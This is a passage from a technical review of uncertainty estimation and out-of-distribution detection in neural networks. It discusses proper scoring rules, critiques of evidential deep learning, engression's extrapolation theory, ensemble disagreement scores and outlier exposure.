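Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function network trained with the same strictly proper loss, cross-entropy. Its class scores are weighted sums of bumps, each centred on a training example and fading with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Only the architecture differs between the two networks, so it determines whether the classifier ends up certain or undecided there.

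Another way to control the output far from the data is to include inputs from those regions in the loss. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, searched near each one for the image on which the network was most confident, and penalised that confidence. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets. The central argument no longer applies in the regions where this training makes p(x) positive instead of zero, but someone has to choose those regions.

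### Inputs with no correct answer

If the sine curve from the earlier example continues, there is a correct predictive distribution at x = 5, even though the training data do not identify it. Other inputs, such as the airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, have no correct predictive distribution. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024) analyse such a case, using a pigeon, in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*.

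The expected loss at an input x has two parts. The Bayes risk, S(Qₓ, Qₓ), is the loss that remains even if the network outputs the true distribution Qₓ, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The excess risk of the network's prediction h(x), S(h(x), Qₓ) − S(Qₓ, Qₓ), measures epistemic uncertainty. For the Brier score, the excess risk is the squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities.

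Both parts depend on Qₓ, the true probabilities of "cat" and "dog" given the picture. Qₓ is meaningful for a rare breed of dog. Pigeons, however, have almost no probability under the training distribution, and Kotelevskii and Panov call Qₓ "vague" for such inputs because there is no good way to define it. This is a deeper problem than missing data, because a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true distribution, and the pigeon doesn't have one.

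Even an output of 50% for each class wouldn't identify the pigeon as unfamiliar, since a blurry picture of a familiar animal can get the same output. This is one reason researchers have looked for networks that output more than a single set of probabilities.

### Predicting a distribution over distributions

Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions. A narrow second-order distribution indicates that the probabilities are well known, and a wide one indicates that they could be almost anything. The method is attractive because it needs only one network and one pass, whereas an ensemble needs several.

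In the standard version for K classes, which Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) describe in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α₁, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. If A is the sum of these parameters, the predicted probability of class k is α_k/A, and the uncertainty is K/A. Here are three possible outputs of a network with three classes:

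| Evidence | Predicted probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.0 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.1 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.1 |

The first row is what you would want for a pigeon, and the second for a familiar input whose class really is random. For numerical outcomes, the network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over the means and variances of Gaussians.

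The usual training loss has two terms. The first is an ordinary loss, such as the log score, averaged over the network's second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions. Minimising this term alone favours putting all the weight on one candidate, because the average loss over several candidates is never lower than the loss of the best one. The second term counteracts this by penalising distance from a flat second-order distribution, multiplied by a constant λ that the developer chooses.

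### One outcome cannot measure two layers of uncertainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman asked whether any loss could extend proper scoring rules from ordinary distributions to second-order ones. The expected value of such a loss would be lowest when the network reports exactly the second-order distribution that describes its uncertainty.

Coins show the difficulty. Suppose Ann is sure that every coin in a bag is fair, while Bob is sure that half of them have two heads and half have two tails. If each coin is flipped once, both predict heads with probability 50%. The expected loss of any report is

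½ × (loss if heads) + ½ × (loss if tails),

and this is the same whether Ann or Bob is right. A loss therefore can't have Ann's belief as its only minimum in Ann's world and Bob's belief as its only minimum in Bob's. The argument works for any two second-order distributions with the same average, so no loss based on single outcomes is strictly proper at this level. Flipping each coin twice would separate the two beliefs, since the flips would match half the time in Ann's world and always in Bob's. But most datasets have only one outcome per input.

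Bengs and colleagues set out to prove the stronger claim that two large classes of losses are not even proper. Losses in the first class are lower exactly when the averaged prediction gives the observed outcome a higher probability. Losses in the second sometimes favour a flatter second-order distribution even though it gives the outcome a lower probability. This second class includes strongly regularised losses and the best-known loss for evidential regression. Bengs and colleagues add that their results don't completely rule out a suitable loss.

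The theorem for the first class seems too strong as stated. When there are only two classes to predict, the Brier score of the averaged prediction meets the theorem's conditions and is proper. The practical conclusion still holds, because this score ignores the width of the second-order distribution and so does not reward the network for reporting that width correctly.

CRPS has the same limitation. Bengs and colleagues credit Whitcomb and Benson with pointing out a similar problem for it in 1996. They explain that the loss compares a distribution over distributions directly with an outcome, when the comparison would require observed probabilities, which don't exist. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, which then influences how much uncertainty the network reports.

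### What determines the reported uncertainty

If the outcomes don't determine the width, what does? Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential networks with a concrete reference. They drew 100 fresh training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the predictions varied. (The group shares three members with the paper by Bengs.)

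The training inputs in their main experiment lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a positive label varied between 0.5 and 0.9. They then examined the networks on inputs from 0 to 1, so half of the range had no training data. Without regularisation, the loss that averages penalties over the candidates gave almost no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, in line with the theory. With regularisation, the bands widened but still differed substantially from the reference, especially in the half without data. Changing λ from 0.001 to 0.5 had little effect on the size of the mismatch.

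They also tested a loss that first averages the candidates into one prediction and then scores it. Many second-order distributions give the same averaged prediction, so this loss has many minima. In 40 training runs on the same data with different starting weights, the learned parameters varied widely. The fourth step of the central argument applies here too, but in this case the starting weights affect the reported uncertainty even on familiar inputs.

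*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact minimum for several popular losses. Shen and colleagues found errors in the proofs of a 2022 paper by the Bengs group, but their own analysis supports that paper's main claim. At the minimum, the parameter for class k is 1 plus the true probability of that class divided by λ. For ten classes and λ = 0.01, the parameters add up to 110 for every familiar input, so the uncertainty is 10/110, or 0.09, whether there are a thousand training images or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but this number depends only on the number of classes and λ, which the developer chooses. When Shen and colleagues trained on increasing amounts of real data, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

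This formula holds for inputs like the training data. On other inputs, a network that outputs the parameters directly can produce any values, as earlier work had warned. Some evidential methods add unfamiliar examples to training and train the network to assign them less evidence. These methods closely resemble detectors trained explicitly to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and Shen and colleagues argue that evidential learning in general is best understood as training such a detector. As a remedy, they propose training several networks on different subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the disagreement among them.

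### How evidential researchers have responded

Pandey, Choi and Yu study how evidential networks train, and they treat these criticisms as a separate issue. They say the Dirichlet prior and the penalty term are designed to produce high uncertainty far from the training data. But the version they study computes the penalty only on training inputs, so the penalty is part of the same average over training data and can't guarantee anything about other inputs.

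Pandey and colleagues also found that, with this design, an example with zero evidence for every class produces no gradient, so the network can't learn from it. An evidential network with ReLU outputs reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, far below an ordinary classifier. To address this, they add a term that encourages evidence for the correct class.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) accept in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data. They reinterpret it as "distributional uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about the class probabilities for one fixed set of network weights. In support, they show that it rises and falls with two established measures of distributional uncertainty. But this agreement is weak evidence, because they compute all three from the same Dirichlet distribution, and their derivation shows that all three shrink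 in proportion to 1/A when A is large. The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble followed a different trend on corrupted images.

Liu and colleagues report mixed detection results. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, their method reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 92.6% against photographs of house numbers, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier evidential method. Against CIFAR-100, which is harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10, their method scored 85.4% and the earlier one 87.7%. They took the earlier methods' results from published papers or released models, so differences in training may explain part of the gap in scores.

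Other users of evidential learning now make weaker claims for it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, accepts the theoretical criticism and treats the method as a heuristic.

A recent benchmark suggests that the heuristic isn't especially good for detection. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty methods on networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On far-OOD images, two evidential methods were among the worst, while a deep ensemble clearly beat a single ordinary network. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both this benchmark and the critiques by Bengs and Jürgens, but the result also agrees with what Shen's separate group had argued.

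### How detection can work without a guarantee

According to the central argument, the loss doesn't determine what a network does outside its training data. An architecture with a helpful tendency, such as the radial basis function network, may still give good results there. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential networks may have a similar tendency, with their scores roughly estimating how common an input's features were in training. They see no conflict between good detection results and scores whose absolute values are meaningless, because detection only requires ordering the inputs correctly.

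Kotelevskii and Panov measured how well detection works with ordinary proper scoring rules. They trained ensembles of 20 classifiers and estimated both parts of the risk, the Bayes risk from the uncertainty within each network's prediction and the excess risk from disagreement between the networks. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Bayes risk | Excess risk |
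|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 84 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 71 | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 85 | 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79 | 73 |

All of these are well above the 50% that guessing would give, although the training loss included no house numbers or deliberately blurred pictures. The pattern also fits the point about pigeons. A blurred cat is still a cat, so there is a true distribution, and disagreement about it is a useful signal. New classes have no true distribution, and for them the uncertainty within each prediction usually worked better, even though it supposedly measures aleatoric uncertainty.

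These experiments don't show how much the scoring rule contributed, because every network was trained with one. A loss can indirectly affect a network's output on unfamiliar inputs by changing which features the network learns. Under additional assumptions about how noise enters the data, fitting the whole distribution can even constrain predictions beyond the training range.

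## When fitting the whole distribution improves predictions beyond the training range

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) gives the best theoretical case for using a CRPS-type loss outside the training range. (Xinwei Shen is not the Shen who criticised evidential learning.) Shen and Meinshausen prove that, under certain conditions, the full distribution of the training outcomes determines the curve even beyond the training inputs, while the mean or median alone would not. These conditions concern how noise enters the data, and they matter more than the choice of loss.

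### Noise before the curve and noise after it

Engression is trained on random draws, as described earlier, with the energy score as its loss. The network g(x, ε) takes the input x and typically 100 random numbers ε, and makes two draws per example at each training step. To predict at a new input, you make a few hundred draws and take their mean, median or quantiles.

Shen and Meinshausen distinguish two kinds of noise. Regression usually assumes post-additive noise, where Y = g(X) + η. With pre-additive noise, Y = g(X + η), so the noise shifts the input before g is applied.

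Suppose a baker sets an oven to X degrees and measures how brown the bread gets. The noise is post-additive if it comes only from an imprecise colour meter, and pre-additive if it comes only from the oven's temperature varying around the setting. With pre-additive noise, an oven never set above 200 degrees has sometimes reached 210, so some of the loaves baked at the 200 setting show how brown bread gets at 210.

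The baker doesn't know which loaves those are, but can work it out from the distribution of outcomes. In a small example adapted from the paper, the curve is g(u) = u + u², the noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the only training inputs are 2 and 3.

| | Pre-additive noise | Post-additive noise |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes at x = 2 | 2 to 12, median 6 | 5 to 7, median 6 |
| Outcomes at x = 3 | 6 to 20, median 12 | 11 to 13, median 12 |

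With pre-additive noise, the highest outcome at x = 2 is 12, which is also the median at x = 3. If the curve always rises and the noise has a median of zero, the largest upward shift the noise can give an input must be 1. The highest outcome at x = 3 is therefore the value of the curve at x = 4, which is 20. This is the correct median at x = 4, although no training input was above 3.

With post-additive noise, the outcomes extend 1 above and below the median at both inputs, whatever the curve's shape elsewhere. Any rising curve that passes through the medians, 6 and 12, fits the data, so its value at 4 could be any number above 12.

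Squared error can't use the extra information even when the noise is pre-additive. It is lowest for any curve that passes through the two means, 6.33 and 12.33. Quantile regression, which fits a separate curve to each chosen quantile, fails for a similar reason. It can learn the whole distribution at 2 and at 3, but nothing links the curve for the highest quantile to the curve for the median. Giving the network random inputs doesn't help if the loss targets a single quantile, because the network then does best by ignoring them. (CRPS is, up to a factor of two, the average of the quantile losses over all levels. Using it with one shared curve makes the difference.)

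### The theorem and how far it reaches

Shen and Meinshausen define extrapolation uncertainty as the largest possible disagreement, up to a given distance outside the training range, between two models that agree inside it. A class of models is extrapolable if this uncertainty is zero at every distance. Straight lines are extrapolable. For the class of all increasing curves, the uncertainty is infinite, because two of them can agree up to the edge of the training range and then diverge at any rate.

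Their main theorem assumes that g is strictly monotone (always rising or always falling) and twice differentiable, and that the noise is unbounded, so shifts of any size can occur in either direction. Models with pre-additive noise are then extrapolable, meaning that any two that give the same distributions at the training inputs give the same distributions everywhere. Under the same assumptions, models with post-additive noise have infinite extrapolation uncertainty. They are extrapolable only if g is restricted to a family of curves that is itself extrapolable, such as straight lines.

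This is consistent with the argument that the loss gives no weight to inputs outside the training data, such as x = 4. But g acts on x + η, and the training data include outcomes for which that sum is close to 4.

Any finite sample contains only a limited range of noise, so Shen and Meinshausen also consider noise that never exceeds some value η_max. Under a few further assumptions, including symmetric noise and a correct model, the data determine the curve up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the largest training input. More noise therefore lets you extrapolate further. In their simulations, the training inputs went up to 2 and the noise effectively reached about 2. Across 20 repetitions, engression's predicted medians hardly varied up to x = 4, while the predictions of networks trained with absolute or squared error varied widely.

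If the slope of the curve can be anything between 0 and L, the possible disagreement about the median grows by L per unit of distance beyond that limit. The rate is the same for ordinary regression, but the growth starts later with engression.

The guarantee ends sooner for high quantiles. If the training inputs in the example covered the whole range up to 3, the median would be guaranteed to be correct up to x = 4, but the 95% quantile, which is the upper end of a 90% interval, only up to 3.1.

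These results assume unlimited data. For quadratic curves, Shen and Meinshausen prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving their bound takes eight times as much data. In *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression*, Chen, Guo and Shen (2026) say that the finite-sample theory for deep networks is limited and provide their own analysis.

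### Results on real data

The first test on real data used hourly air pollution measurements. Shen and Meinshausen predicted nitrogen oxides from the concentration of non-methane hydrocarbons, and trained only on the quarter of the data with the lowest hydrocarbon readings. They used the same architectures, with three to nine layers, for engression and squared-error regression, and trained each one ten times from different starting weights.

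Squared-error training and engression fitted the training range about equally well. Outside it, the squared-error predictions spread over the entire plot, and the spread grew as the networks got deeper. Engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance and then diverged moderately, and depth made little difference to them.

They then ran a much larger comparison on six datasets covering climate, air quality, health, births and gene expression. In each of 59 tasks, the goal was to predict one variable from another. They split the data at five points and trained on either the lower or the upper part, which gave 590 configurations. They chose the settings of the three kinds of network by cross-validation within the training range. The table shows how often each method's squared error outside that range exceeded the best method's by a given margin.

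| Method | Over 10% worse than the best | Over 30% worse | Over 100% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Network, absolute error | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Network, squared error | 56% | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 62% | 28% |

Engression is clearly the safest choice here, but fitting a distribution may not explain all of its advantage. Networks trained with absolute instead of squared error closed much of the gap, even though they still make point predictions. Linear regression also failed badly less often than squared-error networks, which suggests that many of these relationships are nearly linear outside the training range.

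The theorem can't explain all the results either. Most pairs of variables appear in both directions, with each predicting the other. Shen and Meinshausen note that the pre-additive assumption fails in at least one direction unless the relationship is linear. They take the good results as a sign of robustness.

A likely reason is that engression can fit a straight line when the assumption is wrong. In the example with post-additive noise, suppose that engression is restricted to quadratic curves. The outcomes have the same spread at x = 2 and x = 3, and under the pre-additive assumption a constant spread implies a constant slope. With enough data, engression therefore fits the straight line 6x − 6. This gives 18 at x = 4, where the true median is 20, and 54 at x = 10, where it is 110. A straight line is often a sensible guess, and much better than the erratic curves of an ordinary network,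 but it does not recover the true curve, which the theorem guarantees when its assumption holds.

Buriticá and Engelke (2024), who did not develop engression, compare it with their own method in *Progression*. They point out that engression's guarantees cover only one predictor with pre-additive noise. Their method rescales the input and the outcome so that the relationship near the edge of the data becomes almost linear, and its guarantees include many cases with post-additive noise. In their simulations, it predicted better on shifted inputs than random forests and local linear forests. Random forests are an easy baseline because they predict a constant outside the training range. Buriticá and Engelke say that no method is superior in all applications.

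### The loss is replaceable

The extrapolation theorems in *Engression* hold for any loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true distribution. Both CRPS and the log score qualify. However, the proof of the cube-root bound for limited data uses the distance between distributions associated with CRPS. Shen and Meinshausen tried four replacements for CRPS on four simulated curves. Three were kernel scores, which compare draws using measures of similarity other than distance. The fourth was equivalent to the log score, but required a second network during training because random draws don't provide an explicit density.

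The other losses all performed comparably to the energy score and far better than ordinary regression. The loss equivalent to the log score did best on two of the four curves, and a kernel score did best on a third. Shen and Meinshausen prefer the energy score because it is fast and simple and has no extra settings to tune. The simulated data had pre-additive noise, so these results show that the losses are interchangeable when the noise assumption holds.

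The theorem also assumes that noise is added before the curve is applied, and this assumption is harder to replace. A common type of network outputs a mean and a standard deviation and is trained with the Gaussian CRPS. This effectively adds noise after the curve, and nothing ties the standard deviation at one input to the mean at another, so the theorem gives no reason to expect better predictions outside the training range. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to language models by changing the architecture instead of the training objective.

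Even engression networks don't fully match the theorem. They combine the random numbers with the input in the first layer, which resembles pre-additive noise, but their code doesn't force the curve to be monotone, so the architecture could also influence the result. Kanazawa and Gupta's networks were trained with the same loss but diverged outside the training range. No single monotone curve with pre-additive noise can produce their three crossing curves.

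### Better predictions without a warning

Engression is designed for robustness, and succeeding at that doesn't make its predicted spread a good detector of out-of-distribution inputs. With pre-additive noise, the spread depends on how steep the curve is. In the quadratic example, the range of outcomes is 10 wide at x = 2, 14 at x = 3 and 42 at x = 10, so the spread would correctly flag large inputs as unusual.

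Now suppose the curve is log u, the training inputs run from 5 to 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the outcomes is about 0.20 at x = 5, 0.10 at x = 10 and 0.02 at x = 50. A network that extrapolated perfectly would correctly predict a narrower spread at x = 50 than anywhere in its training range. But a detector based on the spread would rate every input above 10 as more familiar than any training input.

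Shen and Meinshausen also tested 95% prediction intervals on three real datasets. About 95% of the training outcomes fell inside them. Outside the training range, engression's intervals still had good coverage, while those from linear methods and quantile forests contained far fewer than 95% of the outcomes. However, engression's intervals leave out the uncertainty from estimating the model on limited data. In the simulations, the predicted distribution eventually drifted away from the true one on three of the four curves. A single network's intervals aren't designed to show where this drift begins.

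Shen and Meinshausen suggest disagreement between separately trained ordinary networks as another possible signal that an input is out-of-distribution. Engression weakens this signal by making the networks' predictions agree, which is a problem when the shared prediction is wrong, as it can be. In the example with post-additive noise, every run with enough data converges on the same straight line. At x = 10, the runs would all predict outcomes between 53 and 55, while the real outcomes lie between 109 and 111.

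### Unseen combinations of inputs

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar values in a new way. For example, a laboratory may have tested many drugs separately at various doses but never together. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) extends engression to this problem with a method called DExtrI.

Their model gives each input its own curve and adds interaction terms of the form g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + η). In a single-drug experiment, one of the doses, x₁ or x₂, is zero, so the weighted sum stays small. The noise η shifts the sum to values that would otherwise require both drugs, much as the fluctuating oven reaches temperatures above its highest setting. Šola and colleagues prove that single-drug data can then determine the distribution of outcomes for every combination of doses within the tested ranges.

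The proof needs stronger conditions than the original theorem. The noise must be unbounded, the interaction part must always increase with the noise, and in the main theorem the interaction curves must belong to a family built from exponentials and polynomials. Every curve must also be analytic, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. *ANGLE* (2026), which adapts engression to outcomes that are angles, also relies on analyticity.

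Restricting the model to analytic curves helps less in practice than this suggests, because two such curves are guaranteed to match outside the training range only if they match exactly inside it. The polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 differs from sin x by at most 0.0002 between −1 and 1, too little to detect with any realistic dataset. But at x = 5, the polynomial is 10.2 while sin x is −0.96.

Šola and colleagues compared DExtrI with three other networks. The table shows mean squared errors on two collections of drug experiments and on two datasets where each training example had at most one input far from its usual value. For the last two, it shows the results from training on 10% of the data.

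| Method | Training loss | O'Neil drugs | ALMANAC drugs | Bike rentals | Gas turbine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | Energy score | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Engression | Energy score | 1.48 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 36.0 |
| Separate curve per input | Squared error | 1.68 | 0.73 | 1.19 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary network | Squared error | 2.52 | 0.81 | 1.76 | 7.48 |

On the O'Neil data, DExtrI trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and predicted 358,560 measurements of drug combinations. It had the lowest error, but its predictions were still rough on a scale where an error of 1 equals the variance of the training outcomes. On ALMANAC, the network with a separate curve for each input did best, although it can't represent interactions between inputs.

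The gas turbine results show that training with the energy score does not by itself guarantee accurate predictions beyond the training range. DExtrI and engression were both trained with it, but engression's error was 28 times DExtrI's and nearly five times that of the ordinary squared-error network. Across six datasets of this kind, each with three sizes of training set, engression beat the ordinary network in only 8 of 18 comparisons. DExtrI had the lowest average error in all 18, but Shen helped to develop both methods, so this is not an independent test.

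## Building a detector and testing what the loss contributed

Some of the scores a detector can use come from the network's predictive distribution, so they depend directly on the training loss. Others need only point predictions or the network's internal features. Researchers who ignore this difference when testing a detector can attribute an effect to the loss when it came from the choice of score.

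### Scores to choose from

The simplest score is the spread of the predictive distribution. Valdenegro-Toro suggests the standard deviation for networks that predict numbers. For classifiers, he suggests the highest class probability or the entropy, which is largest when all classes are equally likely. The highest class probability has been the usual baseline since Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* to predict whether a classifier would get an input wrong and, as a separate problem, to tell whether the input came from a different distribution.

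For a single network with a Gaussian output, the standard deviation σ, the variance and the entropy can be used interchangeably as the detection score. The variance and the entropy both increase with σ, so all three rank the inputs in the same order and give the same AUROC.

Another score is the disagreement between several networks trained on the same task, such as the variance of their predicted means. It also works for point predictions, so it can be used with networks trained with squared error.

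A third option is to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The features are usually the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average, with each direction measured relative to its usual variation. If the features usually vary by 1 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 counts ten times as much in the second. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest training examples, so it doesn't need classes. Both scores work with any training loss.

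Detectors based on feature distances can also fail. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that in several image networks the Mahalanobis score depended heavily on the length of the feature vector, so unfamiliar images with short vectors received scores typical of familiar ones. Rescaling all vectors to the same length greatly improved detection in those networks. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem with networks trained on one type of image, such as tissue slides. Training tends to discard the features that all the slides share, because they don't help to tell the classes apart, but those features would distinguish a slide from a satellite photograph.

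Yang and colleagues also tried the features of DINOv2, a large network trained on many types of image. A detector using these features had an error rate (FPR95) of 1.09% on images of other types (far-OOD), but 81.21% on new classes of the same type (near-OOD). The best features for detecting far-OOD inputs can therefore be nearly useless for near-OOD ones.

Whichever score a detector uses, it needs a threshold, usually set using held-out familiar data. Suppose the threshold passes 95% of familiar inputs and flags 80% of unfamiliar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, 100,000 inputs produce 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

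### Using CRPS to measure disagreement

The two terms of the average CRPS given earlier are the Bayes risk and the excess risk. The Bayes risk is ½ E|Y − Y′|, where Y and Y′ are draws from the true distribution G. The excess risk is ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt, where F is the predicted distribution.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues estimate the Bayes risk and the excess risk from an ensemble, because the true distribution is unknown. Kotelevskii and Panov did the same for classifiers. Fishkov and colleagues treat each network's prediction in turn as the true distribution and score every network's prediction against it. The estimated Bayes risk is the average spread of the individual predictions, and the estimated excess risk is the average divergence between them.

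If both networks in a two-network ensemble output N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, each has a spread term of 1/√π, or about 0.56, and the divergence is zero. If the second network outputs N(2, 1) instead, its spread term is still 0.56. The difference between a draw from each network is then Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, so its average absolute value is 2.10. Subtracting the two spread terms leaves a divergence of 0.97.

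The table adds two more pairs. Its last column shows the squared-error version of the divergence, which is the squared difference between the means.

| Predictions of the two networks | Spread terms | CRPS divergence | Squared-error divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 1) | 0.56, 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.97 | 4 |
| N(0, 25) and N(2, 25) | 2.82, 2.82 | 0.22 | 4 |
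| N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) | 0.56, 1.13 | 0.09 | 0 |

(Fishkov and colleagues average over all four ordered pairs, including each network with itself, so their excess risk for the second row is half of 0.97, or 0.49.)

The last row shows an advantage of the CRPS version, which measures disagreement about the spread as well as the mean. The third row shows a drawback. The means are as far apart as in the second row, but the CRPS divergence is less than a quarter as large because both networks predict a wide spread. Fishkov and colleagues saw the same effect in a controlled test. When they raised all the predicted variances, no version of the excess risk increased, and most versions other than squared error decreased. If the networks predict a wider spread outside the training data, this can hide their disagreement. Adding the two parts helps in this case because the spread term rises.

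### The digit mosaics

Fishkov and colleagues tested these scores on pictures of four handwritten MNIST digits, which the network had to read as a four-digit number. To make unfamiliar pictures, they either replaced all four digits with images from other collections or replaced one digit with a letter. The scores came from ensembles of ten networks. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Spread (Bayes risk, CRPS) | Disagreement (excess risk, CRPS) | Disagreement (excess risk, squared error) |
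|---|---|---|---|
| Four CIFAR-10 photographs | 83.1 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Four house-number photographs | 91.9 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Four pictures of clothing | 80.4 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| A mixture of these | 85.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| A letter in the thousands place | 70.9 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| A letter in the hundreds place | 53.3 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| A letter in the tens place | 53.4 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| A letter in the units place | 52.8 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
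| Average of all eight | 71.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Disagreement detected the unfamiliar pictures better than spread did in every row. The choice of scoring rule mattered far less. The average for excess risk was 82.7 with the log score, 82.5 with CRPS and 82.0 with squared error, each with a standard deviation of about 1.

Fishkov and colleagues trained every network with the log score and then computed the different scores from the same predictions, so the last column is not a result for squared-error training. The experiment supports using disagreement as the detection score, but it can't show whether training with CRPS improves detection.

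The rows with letters show how closely these scores depend on the task. A person would notice a letter in any position. But misreading the last digit changes the answer by at most 9, on a scale that runs to 9,999, so training does little to make the network read that digit accurately. The ensemble's disagreement about the number depends mostly on the first digit.

The best score also depends on what it is used for. When Fishkov and colleagues used the scores to decide which predictions to withhold, total risk under CRPS did best on average, ahead of excess risk. A noisy input can cause a large error even if every network agrees about it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar split for classifiers. The log-score version of epistemic uncertainty was best for detecting unfamiliar images, but the best measure for withholding predictions was the one that matched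 the loss used to judge them.

### What an ensemble adds

Deep ensembles were an early attempt to supply what the loss lacks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained about five networks with a proper scoring rule, each on the full dataset but with the examples in a different order. They also suggested, as an option, training on inputs slightly altered to increase the loss. For Gaussians, the variance of the ensemble's combined prediction is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. For example, combining N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, half of which comes from the disagreement between the means.

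In this design, the scoring rule trains each network to estimate how noisy the outcomes are for a given input, while the ensemble captures uncertainty about which network is right.

In the earlier ReLU example, a unit added w × max(0, x − 3) to the output, and the training data had no influence on w. Networks with different starting values of w agree on the training data but disagree beyond it, by twice the difference in w at x = 5 and by ten times that difference at x = 13. Weight decay removes this disagreement, so a routine training setting can change how well the detector works without much effect on the fit to the training data.

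Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated their method with 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. They judged the variance learned by a network trained on the log score to be better than the variance across five squared-error networks. Combining several log-score networks improved the uncertainty estimates further, especially away from the data. However, this is one small example, and it compares error bands, which puts the squared-error ensemble at a disadvantage. The ensemble's variance leaves out noise in the outcomes, so its bands are too narrow on familiar inputs, but it could still detect unfamiliar inputs by ranking them as more uncertain than familiar ones.

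They also trained classifiers on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The ensemble's predictions became less certain on the letters as networks were added. Agreement among the networks was highest for the letter I, which looks like a 1. The experiment shows that adding networks helped, but it doesn't show what the proper scoring rule contributed, because all the networks were trained with one.

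### Training on outliers

The other way to supply what the loss lacks is to train on unfamiliar inputs, as Hein and colleagues did with noise images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained networks on an auxiliary collection of outliers as well as the usual data, and found that this helped them to detect other kinds of outliers. For a classifier, the total loss is

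loss on familiar examples + λ × penalty on outliers,

where the penalty is lowest if the network gives every class the same probability, and λ sets its weight. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a general version that allows any training loss and any penalty.

A network that predicts numbers has no obvious equivalent of equal class probabilities. One option is to pair each auxiliary outlier with an outcome drawn at random from the training set. CRPS is then lowest if the network outputs the overall distribution of outcomes for every outlier. In the sine example, that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.73, while the correct spread for every familiar input is 0.2, so the outliers would stand out. With squared error, the best output for an outlier would be the overall mean of 0, which is also the correct prediction at x =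 0. Outputting a distribution does help here, but the information about unfamiliar inputs comes from the outliers, not from CRPS.

You could also give any network, including one trained with squared error, an extra output trained to be high on outliers and low on familiar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro warns that such a detector will probably do very well on outliers like those in training and fail on others. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a third class, containing cups and skyscrapers, to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like keyboards and porcupines.

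Outlier exposure is still a leading method for image classifiers. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that equal probabilities are too crude a target, because a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat. They instead use a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. This reduced FPR95 compared with ordinary outlier exposure in all six of their comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.5 points in five and by 9.1 points in the other. The loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found on altered pictures is a reason to test these methods for robustness too.

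### An unfair comparison

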